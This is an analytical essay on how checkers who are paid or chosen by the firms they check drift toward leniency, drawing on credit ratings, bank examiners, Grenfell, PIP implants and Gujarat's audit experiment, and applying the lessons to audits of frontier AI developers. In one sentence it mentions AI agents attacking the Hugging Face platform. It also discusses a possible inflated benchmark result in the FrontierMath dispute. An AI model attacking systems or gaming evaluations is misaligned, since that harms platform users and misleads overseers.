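Competition between rating agencies can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. An issuer can often see a proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it, and the agency usually publishes the rating only if the issuer pays, so an issuer that dislikes one rating can hide it and ask another agency. A president of Moody's rating business once acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

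*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this practice. Suppose there are 100 sound bonds and 100 unsound ones. An honest agency judges each bond correctly 80% of the time, and two agencies make their mistakes independently.

| Ratings that the issuer receives | Sound bonds | Unsound bonds |
|---|---|---|
| One agency in the market: good | 80 | 20 |
| Two agencies: both good | 64 | 4 |
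| Two agencies: one good, one bad | 32 | 32 |
| Two agencies: both bad | 4 | 64 |

With one agency, 20 unsound bonds receive a good rating. With two agencies, 36 receive at least one good rating, and their issuers can publish that rating and hide any bad one. Investors who take a single good rating at face value think the bond has an 80% chance of being sound. But an issuer with two good ratings would normally publish both, so a single one suggests that the other agency's rating was bad, and only half of the bonds with one good and one bad rating are sound.

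Experienced investors will notice when an issuer leaves out a rating, but Bolton and colleagues assume that enough investors will not, and that issuers can profit by selling to them. Under these assumptions, one honest agency serves the market better than two honest ones, because the second gives issuers another chance to get a good rating. Two honest agencies still serve the market better than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

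The lost information is valuable. If issuers had to publish both ratings, a bond with two good ones would have a 94% chance of being sound. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend requiring issuers to disclose every rating they request and to pay the agency before it decides on a rating. They also want a public body to oversee the agencies' methods, because an agency that has already been paid may not work carefully.

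Shopping for ratings probably cannot explain what happened when Fitch grew, because Moody's and S&P publish ratings of almost all American corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays. Complicated mortgage securities are more vulnerable to shopping, because an issuer can stop an agency from rating them by withholding the data it needs.

### State and federal bank examiners

American banks can engage in regulatory arbitrage because choosing between a state and a national charter helps determine who examines them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, after one of its previous regulators had been scrutinising its property appraisals and another had criticised a type of risky mortgage. Washington Mutual, which the same office supervised, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history.

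Such cases do not prove that one regulator is more lenient than another, because weak banks may be the ones that switch. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by studying banks that could not choose their examiner. After a 1994 law, many state-chartered banks alternated between state and federal examinations every 12 or 18 months, depending on their size. Examiners rate a bank's overall condition from 1 (best) to 5. Since the schedule did not depend on the bank's health, state and federal examiners should have given similar ratings on average if they were equally strict.

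Federal examiners rated banks more harshly than state examiners did. From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a 3 or worse, the ratings that signal real concern. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating got worse after a federal visit and partly recovered after the next state visit. The gap was widest in the score for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement.

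The leniency appears to have done harm. States whose examiners were much more lenient than federal examiners had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay the government money they received in the financial crisis. Banks that received very different ratings from their two examiners were also more likely to fail later.

The rotation makes this comparison convincing but limits what it can show about competition, because banks could not choose their next examiner. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy, and partly to their smaller budgets and staff. They found no support for corruption as a cause. A state might therefore go easy on its banks even if they could never leave. Choice makes the gap more dangerous because banks can seek out the more lenient regulator. Agarwal and colleagues found that differences in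 leniency were related to where banks entered or moved.

### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the tower in combustible insulation and Reynobond 55 PE, a cladding panel with a combustible plastic core. Manufacturers of such products paid commercial bodies to certify them. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in 2024, building control, the system in which inspectors check that a project meets the building regulations, also failed to achieve its purpose.

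Certificates gave buyers a form of independent assurance, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that they had become a "powerful marketing tool". The British Board of Agrément certified Reynobond and Kingspan's K15 insulation. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the board "failed to manage the conflict" between keeping customers and being rigorous. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* reports that the board also accepted misleading wording that manufacturers had proposed for their own certificates.

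The inquiry also blamed the board's incompetence and the manufacturers' dishonesty, so the wish to please customers was only one cause. Even a certifier without close competitors can have this wish if its customers could choose to go without a certificate.

Building inspectors in England competed directly for work, because builders had been able to choose between the local council's inspectors and private ones since the 1980s. The Grenfell inquiry found that private inspectors' interest in keeping customers conflicted with their duty to the public, and that competition had given councils a similar conflict. It criticised the largest private inspector, the National House Building Council, for failing to keep its building control free of commercial pressure. At Grenfell, however, the inspector was the local council, which did not properly examine the design or the materials. Public inspectors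 can also fail, because they fear losing work or because they lack the staff and skill to do it.

Reform has gone further for building control than for certificates. Since October 2023, anyone putting up a high-rise residential building in England has had to use the public Building Safety Regulator and can no longer shop around for an inspector. Many builders then waited far longer than the regulator's 12-week target for approval. Speed is one of the main attractions of competing inspectors, so a public monopoly needs enough staff to avoid delays.

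The inquiry also recommended that a new construction regulator take over product certification from commercial bodies, according to The Construction Index's *Grenfell report recommends nationalising product certification*. In February 2025 the government agreed to create a single regulator but not to let it issue certificates. It argued that a regulator that certified products would have a conflict of interest when policing them.

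### Breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

In the European Union, "notified bodies" approve most higher-risk medical devices. These are mainly private organisations that national governments designate. A manufacturer can choose a notified body in any member country, and that body's certificate allows sales in all of them. A lenient body's certificate therefore gives the same legal access to the market as a strict one's.

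Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its checker. For years PIP secretly filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. It never inspected the implants themselves or PIP's business records, which could have revealed what silicone PIP was buying. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after around 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

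In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Nobody has shown that PIP, the breast-implant maker, chose TÜV Rheinland for its leniency, so the case is better evidence that a weak legal minimum can become normal practice. A body that did more would have cost its clients more for a certificate of the same value.

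More direct evidence of competition comes from 2012, when reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of an artificial hip with the flaws of one that its manufacturer had already withdrawn. They found notified bodies willing to take it on. The reporters tested a few organisations, so their test shows that manufacturers could find a lenient body but not how many did.

A 2017 EU regulation still lets manufacturers choose their notified body but restricts that choice. Manufacturers may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and they must disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or that another body refused. Notified bodies must make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Experts from other countries and the European Commission help assess each notified body before its own government designates it.

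These rules make it harder for manufacturers to shop around for a certificate and for governments to protect lax notified bodies at home. They also reduced the number of notified bodies, because each one had to qualify again. In 2023, because devices were at risk of disappearing from the market, the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to move many older devices to the new system.

### When competition raises standards

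Competition among checkers does not always lower standards, as insurance ratings show. For many years, A.M. Best was the only major agency rating American insurers, until S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that S&P set higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar rating. The insurers that sought a second rating from S&P were better than average for their A.M. Best grade.

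Suppose the old agency gives an A to every insurer with less than a 1% chance of failing each year. An insurer with a 0.1% chance then looks no safer than one with a 0.9% chance. If a new agency reserves its A for insurers below 0.3%, the safer insurer will pay for the stricter rating because it lets customers tell the two apart. An A from a more lenient agency would not distinguish them. Insurers still paid for S&P's ratings, but they did so to impress customers who cared about safety and understood that S&P's A was harder to get.

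Competition can also work well when the people who use a judgement pay for it. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Investors pay for analysts' work indirectly, and analysts' short-term forecasts soon turn out to be right or wrong.

Governments can also push each other's standards up. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". The United States let California set stricter limits on car emissions than the national ones. Carmakers designed cleaner cars to avoid losing such a large market, and they then had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. In 1990 Congress raised national standards to California's level and let other states adopt whatever stricter rules California set next. Twelve eastern states asked to do so in 1994.

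The effect depends on what a company must do to escape a rule. A carmaker cannot avoid California's limits by moving its factory to Ohio, because the limits apply to every new car sold in California. A bank that changes its charter can often keep the same customers while moving to a more lenient regulator. Vogel's cases also concern the standards governments set, not how honestly anyone checks compliance. New York's garages were still passing dirty cars long after emissions limits had tightened, and Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that cheated the official tests.

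### AI developers' choice of auditor and state

Like car owners and bond issuers, AI developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors. Some of their customers, such as banks and government departments, may want proof of a strict audit. A careful developer could then gain from hiring a demanding auditor, as the safer insurers did from S&P. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels could help customers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, which a simple pass would not do.

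Customers may still not demand strict enough checks against the worst risks. A bank that buys an AI system cares whether the system leaks the bank's data, but has much less reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to make a weapon. The people whom that weapon could harm have no say in the choice of auditor, much like people who breathe the exhaust from a badly tested car. Competition is therefore more likely to improve checks on privacy and reliability than checks on catastrophic misuse.

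Another concern is that nearly every firm that audits frontier AI is new, and New York's newest garages responded most to competition. New firms have little reputation to protect and depend heavily on each client. AI auditors can at least compete on price, which the garages could not, but a very cheap audit may be shallow.

A developer could also ask several auditors for a private preliminary review and then hire the one with the mildest findings. As with bonds, the published report could mislead even if every auditor were honest. The EU's device rules suggest an inexpensive remedy. A law could require developers to tell the regulator about every auditor they approach and to disclose any audit they end early. Auditors would need to report the same events, so that a developer could not leave one out.

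Whether states compete to be strict or lenient will depend on how they write their laws. If a law covers every large developer that offers models to a state's residents, a developer cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters. It could withdraw from the state, but leaving a large state would be expensive. It would also be difficult to train a model more safely just for Illinois, so a strict rule in one big state could raise standards across the country.

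That could change if states agreed to accept one another's auditors. A developer would then need only one report, which would save money and spare scarce experts from repeating the same work. But the developer could choose an auditor licensed by the most lenient state and use the report everywhere, as device makers can with notified bodies. To avoid that risk, states could require a shared minimum standard before accepting reports, and keep the right to inspect any auditor whose reports they accept.

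## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor

New York's garages and the rating agencies were paid by the people they were checking. A government could instead choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund, so that the auditor wouldn't lose business by writing a strict report. The best test of this idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator worked with four economists to change the audit rules for about half of the eligible plants in two industrial regions.

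### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original scheme, the plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

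These safeguards failed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800. For $480, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which had four parts:

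- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

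The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors. They could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what a second team found.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% just below it, at 75–100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. The cluster in the auditors' reports therefore did not arise because plants had cut pollution just enough to comply, or because of regulatory capture, in which the industry had persuaded the regulator to set a limit that most plants could barely meet. In either case, the back-checks would have found the same cluster.

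The table compares the two systems across all the pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random draw |
| Who paid | The plant | Central pool |
| Typical fee | $480 | $900 |
| Announced chance of a back-check | None | 20% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the reform changed how the same firms behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

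About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mainly from water pollutants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

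The evidence that the reform cut emissions is weaker than the evidence that it made reporting more honest, because part of the estimated cut comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but those figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

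### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the parts together. In the earlier calculation for paid auditors, the reform lowered F (the fees that leniency protects) and raised p (the chance of exposure) at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could accept higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it. If back-checks were the only change, plants would still choose their auditors, so a reputation for leniency would win business. Random assignment alone might leave the fee too low to pay for the laboratory tests. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

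Two comparisons suggest that a government should not expect the full benefit if it only changes who pays the auditor. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest. Once the researchers started back-checking plants in the old system, audit firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at those plants too. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused the changes.

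The researchers, who had no stake in the audit results, also ran the random draw and raised the money for the central pool. The experiment therefore does not show whether a regulator would run the draw as fairly for decades, or whether industry would tolerate a permanent levy. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

### India's national rules

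Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors for its own audit scheme in 2015. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) followed with the national Environment Audit Rules, under which the assignment of auditors to projects "shall be done by a random assignment method".

However, under the rules, an auditor's duties also include audits that a project's owner assigns. Perhaps the random draw covers compulsory audits, and owners may also commission voluntary ones. But if an owner can satisfy the law by hiring an auditor it has picked, the random draw will achieve little.

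The ministry left the amount of the audit fee and the method of payment to later guidelines. The rules bar auditors from having a financial interest in a project or checking their own earlier work, but those bans do not stop an owner from paying the auditor directly. A new agency must monitor auditors' performance, but the rule listing its duties does not mention back-checks.

Honest reports may also have less effect than they did in Gujarat. *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (Mongabay India, 2025) reports that India's pollution control boards have limited capacity to penalise offenders. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique published by Law and Other Things, adds that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

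There are no results yet, because the system has been slow to start. The government did not appoint the supervising agency, the National Productivity Council, until 18 March 2026, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. The council is under the commerce ministry and holds the post for five years. Some draft guidelines appeared on its website by mistake, and the council told readers in its *Corrigendum* to disregard them. Auditors cannot be drawn at random until some are registered, and in late May the council still marked its applications for certification and registration, and its national examination, as "Coming Soon".

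### Who pays for credit ratings

Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. For about four years, the two largest American agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds where the conflict of interest was stronger, because the issuer would pay a high fee or had weak credit.

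The comparison with Moody's helps rule out causes that affected both agencies, such as the recession that began in 1973. It is good evidence that charging issuers made ratings more generous, but weaker evidence that ratings became less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before.

Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, studied how S&P's ratings changed as Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, added companies to its coverage over several years. After Egan-Jones began rating a company, S&P's ratings of that company tracked credit risk more closely, and investors learned more from S&P's upgrades and downgrades. In Becker and Milbourn's study, the growth of Fitch had the opposite effect. Fitch charged issuers, so it could take S&P's customers by giving generous ratings. Egan-Jones had no reason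 to flatter issuers, but it could expose S&P's mistakes. Egan-Jones may not have caused the improvement, though. It chose which companies to cover and may have picked those that investors were already worried about, which S&P might have watched more closely anyway.

Charging investors creates other problems. A fund that already owns a bond may dislike a downgrade as much as the issuer does. Investors who have not paid can often learn the rating from those who have, so an agency struggles to cover its costs. Charging investors also does not guarantee honesty. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) barred Egan-Jones for at least 18 months from issuing officially recognised ratings of governments and asset-backed securities, because the agency had misstated its experience in those fields.

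### Assigned auditors in South Korea

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. South Korea was already a partial exception. Since around 1990, its financial regulators have chosen the auditor for some companies, including many that they considered likely to misreport their profits.

Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these companies with others that chose their own auditors during the 1990s. The companies with assigned auditors had lower "discretionary accruals", which are adjustments to reported profit that normal business does not explain. Large ones can suggest that managers are manipulating the accounts. The result supports assigning auditors, but the regulators had not picked the companies at random. Managers who knew that a regulator suspected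 them may have become more careful whoever audited their books.

After an accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding, South Korea began assigning auditors even to companies that were not under suspicion. Under a law that took effect in 2018, a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must generally accept the regulator's choice for the next three.

In Korea, the company still pays, and it negotiates the fee with an assigned auditor it cannot easily refuse. Companies soon complained that assigned auditors charged much more. Gujarat's flat fee kept auditors from overcharging plants that could not choose another auditor, and from undercutting one another. Korean business groups lobbied against the new system, and in 2024 the government announced that companies with exemplary audit governance could earn a temporary exemption.

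### Mandatory rotation in the EU

The European Union lets companies choose their auditors but limits how long they can keep them. Since 2016, listed companies, banks and insurers have generally had to change audit firms after ten years. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids.

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and can stay for at most ten years. In the first year, $9 million in later fees depends on the client's goodwill. By the tenth year, the auditor can be strict without losing any future audit fees. Rotation should therefore make auditors stricter towards the end of their time with a client, but have little effect at the beginning.

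Italy has required listed companies to rotate auditors since 1975. For much of that time, an auditor could serve at most three terms of three years each. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that auditors were more conservative about reported profits in the third term, when they could not be reappointed, than in the first two. The hope of reappointment may have made them lenient in the earlier terms. But an auditor also knows the company better by the seventh year, which could produce the same pattern.

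Rotation also has costs. In another study of Italy, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year, and that departing auditors charged 7% more than normal in their last.

The limits of rotation are clearer in Gujarat, where auditors routinely falsified readings even though they had to leave a plant after three years. A plant could replace one lenient auditor with another, and an auditor known to be lenient could expect work from other plants. Rotation reduces what an auditor can earn from any one client, but auditors still need to attract new clients.

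### The Franken amendment

The United States came close to assigning rating agencies to issuers after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to add an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a Democrat, to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. The amendment would have created a board, with investors in the majority, to choose which agency gave the first rating to each new structured security, such as a bundle of mortgages. The board could have given more work to agencies that proved accurate. Issuers could still have bought extra ratings from agencies they chose.

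When negotiators from the House and Senate combined their bills, they replaced the requirement with a study by the SEC. The final law required the SEC to set up an assignment system if it found one necessary or appropriate, and to use Franken's version unless it found a better alternative. The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012 and recommended a public roundtable, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never adopted an assignment rule.

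Opponents made three main objections. One was the cost of a new board, which would have to hire staff, collect data and assign agencies quickly enough not to delay sales of securities. Another was that the board might not be competent to judge the agencies. A bad rating can take years to become obvious, and if the board gave out work without regard to quality, weak agencies would have little reason to improve. Opponents also feared that investors would treat an assigned agency's rating as officially endorsed and do less research of their own. This would have worked against another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which required federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules.

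The Gujarat experiment partly answers the objection about cost, since random assignment and back-checks there were cheap compared with the estimated benefits. It does less to answer the objection about competence, because a second team can remeasure a plant's wastewater within days, but no one can quickly measure whether a ten-year security deserved its rating. The concern about official endorsement remains untested because no one tried the system.

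Smaller reforms left the choice with issuers. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay up front. An agency could then earn something even if the issuer disliked its rating, but the issuer could still take its next security to a more generous agency.

### Who funds AI evaluators

A developer that hires its own auditor is in the same position as a plant under Gujarat's old system. But many of the organisations that evaluate frontier AI do not charge developers. Governments fund the American and British testing institutes. Commercial firms such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluate AI systems for clients, according to Curi. If the client is considering buying the system, the evaluator has a reason to find its faults, much as Egan-Jones does when investors pay.

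METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier labs. It relies on donations, including about $17 million raised in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. But it has accepted computing credits and free access to models from developers.

Refusing a developer's money removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. An evaluator that takes no fee may still worry that it will lose early access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. A law could reduce this worry by requiring developers to give any assigned auditor the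 access it needs.

### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

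In January 2025, critics complained that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. It said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, but admitted that it should have pushed harder for transparency. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

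Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But when Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. The first result could still have been honest, because the public model differed from the earlier one, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different set of problems. To tell these explanations apart, a second team would have needed to test the same model under the same conditions, as the engineering colleges did with Gujarat's wastewater.

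The dispute was about secrecy and access as much as money. A developer can pay for a good test without corrupting it, as long as the test's users know who paid and the developer cannot see the questions. Both conditions are easier to meet than building a new payment system, so an evaluator could insist on them in any contract. They would not be enough for a yearly safety audit, because the auditor would still want the developer's business next year.

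### Levy, pool or philanthropy

A compulsory levy on developers would be the closest equivalent to the central pool in Gujarat. A public body could collect the money and assign auditors from an approved list. If a moderately deep audit costs about $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, auditing six developers once a year would require a levy of at least $6 million a year, plus the cost of back-checks.

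No single developer could punish a strict auditor by withholding the levy, but developers could lobby together to keep it small. The law should therefore set the amount in advance. It should also not let developers negotiate auditors' deadlines in return for paying, as drug makers negotiate review deadlines with the FDA. The body that assigns auditors would also become a target for capture. Assigning auditors by a random draw that outsiders can verify would make favouritism harder.

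A voluntary pool is easier to start because it needs no legislation. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million to support independent research, including the development of new evaluations. A pool makes an evaluator less dependent on any one company. But contributors can stop paying, and a developer that expects bad results can decline to join, so a voluntary pool is better suited to research than to compulsory audits.

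Philanthropy can fund work that developers would never commission, such as unwelcome investigations. But donors can change their priorities, and some have financial ties to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune provides much of the philanthropic funding for AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic. Donors also have no obligation to pay for an audit of every developer every year. Their money would be more useful for independent back-checks of the auditors paid through the levy.

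Random assignment would need some changes for AI. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms for hundreds of plants, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and few qualified auditors. An auditor that specialises in cyberattacks may know little about biological weapons, so auditors should be drawn only from firms qualified for the task. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where they need a long time to understand a client. A fixed term of perhaps three years would suit AI audits, as long as the developer could neither end it early nor renew it.

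Back-checks would also have to work differently. If six developers each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of the audits would mean about one back-check a year across the whole industry. Repeating a random 20% of the tests within every audit would be better, because it would put every auditor at risk of exposure. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the model the auditor tested, because a later version might behave differently. Repeating tests would work for measurable results, such as how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but a second team could reasonably disagree with the first about whether a company manages its risks well.

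## Whether reputation keeps auditors honest or auditors need inspecting

Back-checks would be unnecessary if auditors stayed honest to protect their reputations. Audit firms and rating agencies have long argued that they do, since nobody would pay for a report that others didn't believe. In the earlier calculation for paid auditors, a valuable reputation increases L, the auditor's loss if someone exposes its leniency.

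### Why a large auditor has more to lose

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo set out the best-known version of this argument in 1981. An auditor spends heavily in its first year with a client learning how the business works, and earns the money back in later years. The client can threaten to take those later profits away. But the auditor earns similar profits from its other clients, some of which may leave if they learn that it hid a fault. DeAngelo concluded that an auditor with more clients has more to lose by lying for any one of them.

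Suppose an auditor has n clients, each worth the same future profit F, and a share s of the other clients would leave after an exposure. The loss L is then s × (n − 1) × F. With that value of L, F cancels out of the earlier condition for leniency, which becomes:

p < 1 ÷ (s × (n − 1))

If exposure would drive away every other client, an auditor with 11 clients profits from leniency toward one of them when the chance of exposure is below 10%. For an auditor with 101 clients, the chance has to be below 1%. But if only a tenth of the others would leave, the larger auditor's threshold rises to 10% as well. Size therefore deters leniency only if clients react to bad news about their auditor.

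The evidence on whether larger auditors do better audits is mixed. SciSpace's *Quality audit* summarises a study in which clients of smaller auditors used accounting adjustments to raise their reported income more than clients of the six largest firms did. However, companies with honest managers may prefer large auditors, which could explain some of the difference. The audit scholar Jere Francis found in his early studies that large firms did better audits, but he says more recent research shows that this is not always true.

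### When the best-paid work is the riskiest

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, modelled a rating agency that earns some of its income from rating complex products, such as bundles of mortgages, and the rest from other business. Investors don't know whether the agency is honest or opportunistic, so they judge it by its record. Each time a highly rated product does well, they trust the agency more, and issuers will pay more for its ratings. If a highly rated product fails, investors conclude that the agency lied.

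An opportunistic rating agency weighs the fee for a generous rating today against the income it could lose later. Reputation keeps it honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise, it sometimes inflates its ratings, and it always does so once its reputation is good enough, because it then has little to gain from more trust and can charge the most for a generous rating. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence that an agency will stay honest.

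The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis reported that structured products rose from 33% of Moody's revenue in 2000 to 44% in 2006, a change that is risky under the model. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. This fits the model, but Moody's also underestimated how far house prices could fall, and these figures cannot separate bias from honest error.

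Mathis and colleagues recommend a "platform-pays" system, in which issuers pay a central platform that chooses and pays the rating agency. This resembles Gujarat's central pool and Senator Franken's rating board.

Reputation can also distort the work of a rating agency that isn't trying to please its clients. Beatriz Mariano argues in VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* that an agency that wants to look reliable may suppress private evidence that contradicts the general opinion, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with everyone else.

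### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest audit firms, so by DeAngelo's argument it should have been among the most honest. In June 2001 the SEC found that Andersen had knowingly or recklessly approved false accounts at the rubbish collector Waste Management. Andersen paid a $7 million penalty and kept most of its clients.

The energy company Enron went bankrupt that December. It had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. That was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office. In February 2001 Andersen partners had discussed whether to drop Enron and decided to keep it as a client. A record of the meeting mentions that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. An investigation for Enron's board later concluded that Andersen had failed to meet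 its professional responsibilities.

Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as the scandal broke, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but Andersen had long since stopped auditing.

Andersen as a whole had far more to lose than Enron could ever pay it. But the Houston partners made the decisions, and their own careers depended heavily on that one client. They also had little reason to expect ruin, since the Waste Management case had cost the firm so little. Andersen's collapse left only four very large audit firms, which gives regulators a reason to avoid destroying another.

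### EY and Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

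Some German clients, including Commerzbank, moved to other auditors, but EY's worldwide revenue kept growing, so s in the formula was small. Clients in other countries may have seen Wirecard as a German problem, or had few alternatives among the large firms.

Wirecard also shows how much an auditor's instructions matter. In 2019, after the Financial Times reported suspicious transactions, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate them. Six months later KPMG said it could not verify whether much of the company's reported revenue existed. Wirecard was paying both KPMG and EY, but it had asked KPMG to look into specific accusations, while EY was doing a routine annual audit that the company needed.

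### Certificates that satisfy customers

Many companies buy audits mainly because their customers demand a certificate. In August 2012, the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. RINA had a Pakistani subcontractor do the inspection. About three weeks later, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits.

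In 2020 a Karachi court found that two men had started the fire to extort money from the factory's owners. The arson does not explain why workers in a certified factory could not get out. RINA denied responsibility. Italy's contact point for the OECD guidelines on business conduct tried to mediate between RINA and the victims' representatives, but RINA did not sign the proposed settlement. Survivors and relatives sued the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, but a German court dismissed the case in 2019 because they had filed too late.

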